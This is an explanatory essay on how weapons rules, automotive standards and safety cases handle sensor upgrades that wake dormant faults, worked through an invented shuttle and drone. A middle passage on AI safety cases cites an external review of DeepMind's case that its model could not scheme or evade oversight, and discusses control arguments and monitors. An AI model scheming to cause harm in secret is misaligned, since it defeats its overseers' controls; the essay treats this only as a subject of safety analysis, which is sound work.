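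Some weapons do not need the senior review. One exemption covers human-supervised defences that protect bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, which would probably include a Patriot battery guarding a base. Another covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that "specific target groups" is unclear, using the example of a swarm of drones sent to attack a particular formation of tanks. If the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

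With poor recognition, the swarm would probably lose the tanks, so it would be unlikely to attack any that nobody had selected. Better recognition would let it keep searching, and it might then attack such tanks. The directive leaves open the definition that determines whether the upgraded swarm needs a senior review.

The directive's testing rules apply more widely, including to exempt weapons. After a weapon's first operational tests, any changes must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Adding the thermal camera degrades no such feature, because nobody had listed the drone's inability to see at night as one.

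Testers must also look for new *operating states*, such as a new search mode. If the table showing which states can follow each other has changed, the whole system may have to go through operational testing again. The camera makes it possible for the drone to go from searching to attacking in the dark, but it doesn't change the table, because the drone's software already allowed that step at any hour.

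The directive still gives a tester grounds to insist on examining the targeting rules, though it does not require this. Before fielding, the senior officials must verify that somebody is monitoring changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use", and a thermal camera changes the data inputs.

Few people outside the Pentagon would learn the result. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the process. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises a provision Congress has since passed on the notification of such waivers.

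The directive's wording may already have changed. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of a weapon should now include the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets. Under that definition, upgrading the software could count as changing a weapon, even if the missiles stayed the same.

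Also in June, a Senate committee approved a draft law that would write the review process into statute. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would require weapons to keep records of target selection data and logic, and would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Those records could reveal a rule that took effect only after an upgrade. The draft would also give the Pentagon's operational test office more work, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

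### Legal review of modified weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews includes existing weapons modified in a way that alters their function, and weapons that have changed since passing an earlier review. A drone fitted with a thermal camera that lets it attack at night would qualify on either ground.

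The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of any intended "modification" of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. This wording is broader than the test for senior approval because the modification does not have to make the weapon substantially different.

Lawyers reviewing the drone would ask, among other things, whether its users can direct it at military targets. The new camera makes them more likely to conclude that users can, because the drone now distinguishes a lorry from a tank at night. But the lawyers could still miss an old rule that treats every lorry near the front as military if they saw recognition scores and no results for that rule. They could also easily miss the effect of the drone's longer reach, which can outweigh its better accuracy, as it did for the weapon that searched a larger area. Article 36 does not require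 states to publish their findings, so outsiders can rarely tell what the lawyers examined.

The table compares the regimes for a sensor upgrade that leaves the decision layer alone.

| Regime | Does a sensor change trigger review? | Does the review reach the unchanged decision layer? | Who sees the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Yes, as a design modification | Yes on paper, depending on the scenes tested | The company and anyone it has to satisfy |
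| UL 4600 | Yes, through impact analysis | Only where the safety case records a link | The company and an independent assessor |
| UN regulation | Probably, if it affects the approved system | Through the safety case, in as much depth as the authority demands | The approval authority |
| US recalls | No, only a defect does | Yes, if the defect is there | The public |
| ISO 10218 | Yes, if it could affect safety | Usually, because the installer recalculates distances | The installer and the employer |
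| Directive 3000.09 | Testing yes, senior review only if the weapon "substantially" differs | Possibly, at the testers' discretion | Pentagon officials and, in part, Congress |
| Article 36 | Yes, under the ICRC's guide | Only as far as it bears on legality | The government |

### The case for light requirements

Developers have a good argument against reviewing every upgrade at length. Poor perception injures people, and each week of delay keeps the worse sensor in use. Slow approval would also hold up corrections to bad rules, such as Waymo's school-bus correction, which reached every affected car within two weeks. Directive 3000.09 itself requires officials to verify, before a weapon is fielded, that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. If each release means months of paperwork, developers will save up their changes and release them together, which makes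 it harder to identify which one caused a problem.

A rough calculation shows how strong this argument is. Let *b* be the number of injuries an upgrade prevents each week, *w* the length of the review in weeks, *p* the chance that the upgrade exposes a dangerous rule that the review would catch, and *h* the number of injuries the rule would cause before somebody corrected it. The review prevents more injuries than it costs if

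p·h > w·b

Suppose the upgrade would prevent one injury every two weeks and has a 5% chance of exposing such a rule. Delaying it two weeks for a review would then allow one injury that the upgrade would have prevented, so the review is worthwhile only if the rule would have caused more than 20 injuries. Few driving faults would go uncorrected long enough to cause that many. A three-month review would be far harder to justify.

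A review need not take two weeks, however. If engineers can rerun stored recordings through the upgraded car's software in a day, the delay leads to about 0.07 injuries, and the check is worthwhile if the rule would have caused more than 1.4 injuries. A quick check will miss some faults that a long one would find, which lowers *p*, but in this example the longer review would be better only if the quick one missed most of those faults. Waymo's quick correction partly supports this argument, because a routine release had made the correction necessary.

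For weapons, *h* can be much larger, because a single false engagement may kill everybody in a building or an aircraft. Delay can also do more harm, if soldiers are dying for lack of the upgrade or if it would prevent attacks on the wrong target. Both sides of this comparison are hard to estimate in wartime, and the officials who make the estimates are usually accountable for the soldiers but not for the civilians at risk from the drone.

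## Writing a safety case that does not depend on poor perception

Most of these regimes rely on the developer to notice that poor perception was keeping a bad rule from running. A developer is more likely to notice this if the safety case lists every reason the system has been safe so far, including unplanned ones.

In an invented example, a driverless shuttle carries passengers between a railway station and a hospital on a road with a 50 km/h limit. Its sensors reach 25 metres, and it always drives slowly enough to stop within that distance. Because some passengers stand, it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared. With a reaction time of half a second, this limits it to 33 km/h. It has run for a year without hurting anyone. The operator now wants sensors that reach 100 metres. The same rule would then allow 68 km/h, so the shuttle would travel at the road's limit.

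### Claims, arguments and evidence

British nuclear engineers formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and carmakers, hospitals and AI developers have since adopted it. A safety case starts with a main claim, here that the shuttle is acceptably safe on the hospital route. Engineers divide this claim into narrower ones until evidence, such as a test record, can support each one directly. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Reviewers look for *defeaters*, doubts that would overturn a claim if nobody could answer them.

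One of the narrower safety claims about the shuttle is that it does not hit oncoming traffic while overtaking. The evidence is a year without such a collision, but nobody wrote down the argument. The planner has a rule that lets the shuttle pull out around a stopped vehicle if it can see 80 metres of clear road in the oncoming lane. Its perception range is 25 metres, so it almost never meets this condition and waits behind the vehicle instead.

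The rule requires too short a distance. The shuttle needs 8 seconds and 30 metres of road to get around a stopped van, and an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers another 111 metres in that time, so the rule should require at least 141 metres. This error is a dormant decision fault that sensors with a range of 100 metres would activate.

### Arguments from inability

The missing argument is that the shuttle cannot overtake because it cannot see far enough. In *Safety Cases*, a paper on advanced AI models, Clymer and colleagues (2024) call this an inability argument. In their example, an infant cannot steal a diamond, whatever the security. An adult robber in jail cannot steal it either, but only because somebody locked the door, so they call this a control argument. A perception limit supports an inability argument, which stops holding once the shuttle can see far enough, just as the infant will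 grow up. A deliberate limit supports a control argument, which does not depend on the shuttle seeing poorly.

To make an inability argument, a developer first lists the ways the system could cause unacceptable harm. The developer then designs safer stand-in tasks that the system would have to master before it could cause that harm, and shows that the system fails them even after training. The developer must also show that the system will keep failing as it learns or as people modify it. A sensor upgrade is one such modification, so the argument no longer holds after an upgrade unless the developer makes it again for the upgraded system.

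Clymer and colleagues rate the argument as practical and potentially strong, but say it scales poorly to more capable systems. They advise developers to show a margin of safety, meaning how far the system is from having the dangerous ability. The shuttle's overtaking rule requires 80 metres of visibility and its sensors provide 25, so the margin is 55 metres. Sensors with a range of 60 metres would reduce the margin to 20 metres, and the proposed sensors would eliminate it.

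Later work gave these arguments a more formal structure. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) breaks the claim that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks into sub-claims, each with its own test results. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a case based on evidence that the model has not crossed any capability "red lines".

Google DeepMind published a full inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model was not stealthy enough, or not aware enough of its own situation, to cause severe harm in secret. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers, who spent about four person-months on the case. Among other things, they were concerned about how long it would stay valid, because DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities whose absence the case relied on.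 They wanted the case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

An operator who orders better sensors is in the same position. The shuttle's safety case could include the sentence "This claim lapses if the shuttle can see 80 metres of the oncoming lane by any means." That wording would cover a new sensor, a radio message from another vehicle and a camera on a lamp post.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks the DeepMind case so that it relies mainly on control measures, and finds that many defeaters "would be fatal for an inability argument alone" but matter less in the new version. It argues that there is a strong case for dropping the inability branch. That seems too strict for machines, since some inabilities are hard to lose by accident. If the shuttle's motor could not push it past 40 km/h, for example,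 nobody would change that limit without noticing.

### A thousand clean encounters

In its first year the shuttle came up behind 1,000 stopped vehicles and hit nothing. Dividing failures by encounters gives a failure rate of zero, which Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, call likely optimistic. They recommend an upper bound instead. If the chance of failure in each encounter is *p*, the chance of *n* clean encounters in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of *p* that would make such a run happen only 5% of the time:

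(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 encounters the bound is about 0.3%. But the shuttle waited in 900 of them and used its overtaking rule in the other 100, all on a straight stretch near the station, where a roadside camera shows it the oncoming lane. So *n* is 100 for the rule, and the bound is about 3%. If the upgraded shuttle used the rule in 90% of encounters, the bound for all encounters would be about 2.7%, even if waiting carried no risk.

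Even 3% may be too favourable. The formula assumes that encounters are independent and equally risky, but a hundred overtakings on one quiet straight are weak evidence about the bend by the hospital. Splitting the record by situation helps. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating how reliable machine-learning components are, uses a separate failure probability for each situation. A rule that has never run has no clean encounters, so its bound is 100%.

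By the same arithmetic, a clean record alone cannot show that deaths will be rare enough. Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation that a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as the average American driver. A shuttle company will never drive that far, so its safety case has to include other reasons for confidence.

### How much the old record is worth after an upgrade

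Some standards would require the operator to start again. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that the general safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past service as evidence only for an identical system used in identical conditions. They consider this needlessly strict, since small changes rarely ruin a system.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how far the record of an old system can support a new one that people think is better. Let *p_A* be the old system's chance of failing when something calls on it to act, and *c* an assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse. If the assessor knows *p_A*, the worst-case expected failure rate of the new system is

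c·p_A + (1 − c)·1

The formula is pessimistic in both cases. It treats the two systems as equally bad if the new one is no worse, and treats the new one as failing every time if it is worse. With *p_A* at 0.1% and *c* at 90%, the result is about 10%.

Testing the new system quickly lowers the worst-case figure. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of an assessor who is 99% sure that the old system fails at most 0.1% of the time and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The worst-case figure starts at 11% and falls to 0.5% after 10 clean tests and 0.104% after 1,000, but no number of clean tests will take it below 0.1%. To get below that, the assessor needs evidence that the old system failed much less than 0.1% of the time.

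Littlewood and colleagues show that it is optimistic to treat the new system as exactly like the old one and then update on test results, even for an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse. Suppose the old system might have been terrible. The assessor assumes that the new one might be equally terrible, and a few clean tests rule that out. But the new system might have improved only to mediocre, and mediocre systems pass a few tests fairly often, so those tests don't rule that out.

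Doubt about the improvement greatly increases the testing needed. In another of their examples, an assessor with 90% confidence in the improvement needs 100,000 failure-free runs to support a failure rate of 1.14 in 10,000. A standard calculation that ignores the old system would require about 40,000.

The safety case therefore depends on where *c* comes from, and the sensor's own test results are a tempting but inadequate source for the shuttle. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a more reliable component can make a system less reliable if the component's specification misdescribes what the system needs. The new sensor may meet its specification by detecting every vehicle within 100 metres, but the shuttle will still pull out when it needs 141 metres to do so safely.

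The mathematics also depends on both systems doing the same job in the same surroundings. A shuttle that drives at 50 km/h and enters the oncoming lane would meet situations that the old one never did. Littlewood and colleagues mention the Ariane 5 rocket, whose builders reused a guidance unit from Ariane 4 in the mistaken belief that the new rocket would be no more demanding. According to Bishop and colleagues, the first version of Ariane 5's control system had a 100% chance of destroying the rocket.

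### An upgrade that can only brake

Salako and colleagues describe a design that makes it much easier to defend the claim that a new system improves on the old one. Engineers add an independent monitor to the old system, and the monitor can only trigger a safety action. The new system then fails only where the old one would also have failed, so it is no worse, however good or bad the old one was.

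The shuttle's engineers can do nearly the same with the new sensors. In the first release, anything the sensors detect beyond 25 metres may slow the shuttle but may not permit any action the old system would have blocked. The shuttle still travels at no more than 33 km/h and waits behind stopped vans, but it brakes earlier, which is the main safety benefit of the upgrade. The extra braking adds some risk because it can throw a standing passenger or surprise a driver behind.

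Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, call this condition unconditional improvement. They found that without it, more failure-free operation of an old vehicle can reduce confidence in its successor. In one of their examples, confidence in the new version rose until the old one had completed about 500 million failure-free demands, and then fell. The assumptions allowed for the possibility that the old version was very safe and the new one was not, and a longer failure-free record for the old version gave that possibility more weight.

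Under unconditional improvement, the effect disappears. If the old version has an unlimited clean record and the new one has *n* clean demands, the lowest justified confidence that the new version fails no more often than *p* is

φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here φ is the confidence that the change was an improvement and ε is the stricter failure rate the designers aimed for. With φ at 90%, *p* at 1 in 1,000 and ε at 1 in 10,000, confidence starts at 90% and reaches about 96% after 1,000 failure-free demands. Even an endless record for the old shuttle can't raise the starting confidence above φ.

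No published figure shows how much new testing the old evidence can replace when new sensors also permit new actions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated such a figure for an unchanged vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios could replace about 120 summer ones. They left changes to the vehicle itself for future work.

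The operator has to recount the evidence by checking what each part of it depended on. A year of data on the shuttle's brakes, doors and passengers still applies if the shuttle keeps to 33 km/h, but much of it is of little use at 50 km/h, because the energy in a crash is 2.3 times as high. The 900 encounters in which the shuttle waited are still evidence about its safety when it waits.

### Writing down what the shuttle could not do

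Before anyone installs the new sensors, the engineers should list every hazard that only the current sensors' short range has controlled, and set a written limit for each hazard that will still apply after the upgrade.

| Hazard | Why it does not happen now | Written limit |
|---|---|---|
| Driving at 50 km/h among pedestrians | The shuttle cannot see far enough to go above 33 km/h | Speed cap of 33 km/h |
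| Pulling out into oncoming traffic | It almost never sees 80 metres of clear road | No entry into the oncoming lane |
| Turning across traffic at the hospital gate | It never sees a long enough gap, so it drives on to the roundabout | Turn removed from the permitted route |

Separate software should enforce the limits, so that a new version of the planner cannot drop them by accident. Each limit also needs a named person who may lift it and a list of the evidence that person must see first.

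The team that built the shuttle is poorly suited to write this list, because it has spent a year watching the shuttle behave well. Clymer and colleagues suggest that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and that the regulator read it alongside the safety case. An outsider would probably find all three hazards in the table by riding the shuttle for a day and asking at each pause why it had not moved.

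Engineers have to measure the effectiveness of a separate safety layer again with every new version of the planner. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and paired it with a monitor that braked when a crash was close. As the network improved, the monitor could become less effective, because the network's remaining mistakes were increasingly of kinds that the monitor could not handle. Suppose a network would crash 100 times in a million kilometres and the monitor prevents 90% of those crashes, leaving 10. If a better network would crash only 50 times but the monitor now prevents 70% of those crashes, 15 remain. A fixed speed cap is less exposed to this problem because it does not need to recognise hazards.

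### Finding rules that have never run

The perfect-perception test is the easiest way to find the overtaking fault. In simulation, engineers place an oncoming car at different distances. When the car is 90 metres away, the planner starts to overtake, and the shuttle and the car collide. The engineers correct the rule to require 141 metres plus a margin. The new sensors cannot detect cars that far away, so the shuttle will still wait behind vans, but it will now do so because of a correct rule and a documented limit.

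This works only if somebody thinks to test overtaking, and engineers can use the shuttle's logs to find what to test. They count how often each rule in the planner ran during the year and sort the rules from least to most used. The rule for turning at the hospital gate never ran. The overtaking rule ran 100 times, always in the same place. A rarely used rule may still be sound, as the one for a fire on board should be, but the shuttle's clean record provides almost no evidence either way. If the planner is a neural network with no separate rules, the engineers can count actions instead, such as speeds reached and gaps accepted.

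The operator next fits the new sensors and tests the upgraded software in shadow mode. The old system keeps driving while a second computer runs the upgraded software on the live sensor data and records what it would have done. Suppose the shuttle meets 80 stopped vehicles in a month, and the upgraded software would have pulled out to pass 50 of them. If the recordings show that an oncoming car passed within the next 8 seconds in two of those cases, the engineers have found the fault on the real route without putting anyone at risk.

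Shadow mode shows only the first decision that differs. Once the real shuttle has stayed in its lane, nobody can observe how the oncoming driver would have reacted if the shuttle had pulled out. Terrosi and colleagues faced a similar problem in their simulations. They recorded every alert the monitor raised with its braking switched off, then replayed each crash with braking switched on for only the last two seconds. If the monitor had braked earlier in the trip, the car would have arrived late and might never have met the hazard. Engineers can likewise continue each shadow-mode disagreement in simulation, although the result is only as realistic as the simulated drivers.

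### Release in stages

After shadow mode, the operator can lift the limits one at a time, each with a written condition for going back.

| Stage | What the new sensors may do | Go back if |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Record decisions only | Not needed, since the old system drives |
| Braking only | Slow the shuttle | Three needless hard stops in the first 300 encounters |
| Faster on one stretch | Permit 40 km/h where a fence separates pedestrians | Any contact, or any stop within a metre of a person |
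| Turning at the gate | Permit the turn outside visiting hours | Any oncoming driver has to brake |

The threshold is three stops because the safety case claims that needless hard stops happen at most once in 1,000 encounters. If that claim is true, there is only about a 0.4% chance of three or more in the first 300. If that many occur, the claim is probably false and the operator should withdraw the release. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes such measures as safety performance indicators, which show during service whether a claim still holds.

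Bishop and colleagues calculated how quickly such a release can grow. Let *P* be the confidence, before release, that the system has no fault capable of causing a mishap. If it does have one, let *x* be the chance that it would have got through its service so far without a mishap anyway. The chance of getting through *k* times as much further service is then

R = [P + (1 − P)·x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P)·x]

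Nobody knows *x*, so the assessor uses whichever value makes *R* smallest. With *P* at 82%, *R* is at least 95% for *k* = 1, so each clean month justifies about one more month of the same service. For the same bound on *R*, *k* rises to 5 with *P* at 92%. With *P* at 50%, *k* falls to 0.2, and ten clean months justify only two more. An operator who has not looked for dormant faults has little reason to claim 92%, so the search is worth the effort because it allows a faster release.

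Service is measured in vehicle-months, so a growing fleet uses up the allowance sooner. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles run for two years on a restricted site, with *k* at 5. If the owner then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the period the owner can be confident about drops to ten months. Adding three a month for the first year instead reduces that period only to about fifteen months.

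The formula also assumes that the system stays the same, but software rarely does. During a staged release, some shuttles will have the new version while others still have the old one. If two shuttles with different versions meet on the hospital road, each may predict that the other will wait. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for evidence that different versions interact safely, followed by an update to the safety case.

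### The same steps for a weapon

The drone could not recognise vehicles at night until it got a thermal camera, so its list of hidden hazards starts with every attack after dark. The written limits would cover hours, area and types of target, and would stay in force after the upgrade. Testers can run the perfect-perception test much as they would for the shuttle, by giving the targeting rules accurate descriptions of a farm lorry, an ambulance and a tank and recording which of these the rules select.

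Logs are scarcer, because an attack drone destroys itself and leaves only the data it transmitted. Engineers can run the seeker in shadow mode by mounting it on a reusable aircraft without a warhead and recording what it would have attacked. To show with 95% confidence that the seeker mistakes fewer than 1% of harmless objects for targets, they would have to test it on about 300 harmless objects without an error. Even at an error rate of 1%, the weapon described earlier, which searched 10 km², would attack a harmless object in roughly one search out of five.

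A training range has few tractors, so testers should add more. Salako and colleagues show why this is sound, using an overall error rate that is the sum of *t·q* over all object types, where *t* is each type's share of the objects and *q* is its error rate. Suppose the seeker misidentifies 2% of tractors and 0.1% of vans. If half the test objects are tractors and the rest are vans, the overall error rate is 1.05%. In a district where tractors make up only 5% of these objects, it is about 0.2%. The test therefore overstates the danger in that district, which is safer than understating it.

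The reasoning fails if *q* changes between testing and war, and an enemy who uses decoys or hides launchers in farm lorries will change it. Staged release doesn't solve this, since a few dozen attacks provide little evidence and an error may kill a family. The safety case therefore has to depend mostly on the written limits on area, hours and targets, and commanders under pressure will want to lift them.

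### Objections to the method

Perfect-perception tests miss failures that arise only when a planner receives flickering or misplaced detections, as the crash searches by Sadeghi and colleagues demonstrated. Engineers can answer part of this objection by also running every scene with recorded output from the old sensors and from the new ones, which finds more faults. They have no adequate answer to the rest of it, because any practical number of runs will miss rare combinations of errors and so cannot show that no faults are left.

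End-to-end systems are harder still, because engineers have no list of objects to replace with the true list. The best response is to use measures outside the network, such as speed caps, barred lanes and shadow mode, which do not depend on how it reaches its decisions. Terrosi and colleagues' driving network was a black box of this kind, and their monitor could respond only to its actions. But outside limits work only for harms that engineers can describe simply. For example, a network may learn that people who look at the shuttle will not step out, and so drive on at a permitted 30 km/h. A speed cap would not prevent this. For such habits, the method offers only a count of clean encounters, with its wide bound.

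A third complaint, which is true, is that a large planner contains far too many dormant rules to list. Engineers can instead make a much shorter list of what the old shuttle did, such as its speeds, lanes, turns and distances from people, and block everything else until somebody has tested it. This still misses rules that produce an ordinary action at the wrong moment, and it would also block a new swerve that might save a cyclist. Exceptions for emergencies help with the second problem, but each one allows some untested behaviour.

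The most serious objection to caution is that more people will die while the old sensors stay in use. The shuttle can largely avoid this because the braking-only release needs only a short check and brings most of the safety benefit, so the long tests delay only the faster journeys. Koopman and Widen add that a lower total of injuries is not enough to justify an upgrade, because the upgrade can shift risk from one group to another or include an unreasonably dangerous feature. Few parents would accept faster shuttles that saved two passengers from injury but ran over one more child outside the hospital.

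That answer works only where the protective part of an upgrade can be released without the dangerous part. An air-defence battery upgraded to recognise a new type of missile protects nobody from that missile until it is allowed to fire at it, and it could then shoot down an airliner that its software mistakes for one. Getting a person to approve each launch may take longer than the missile's flight. The method does not determine how to weigh the risk to people under the missile against the risk to people in the airliner, so somebody has to decide, usually with little data on either.
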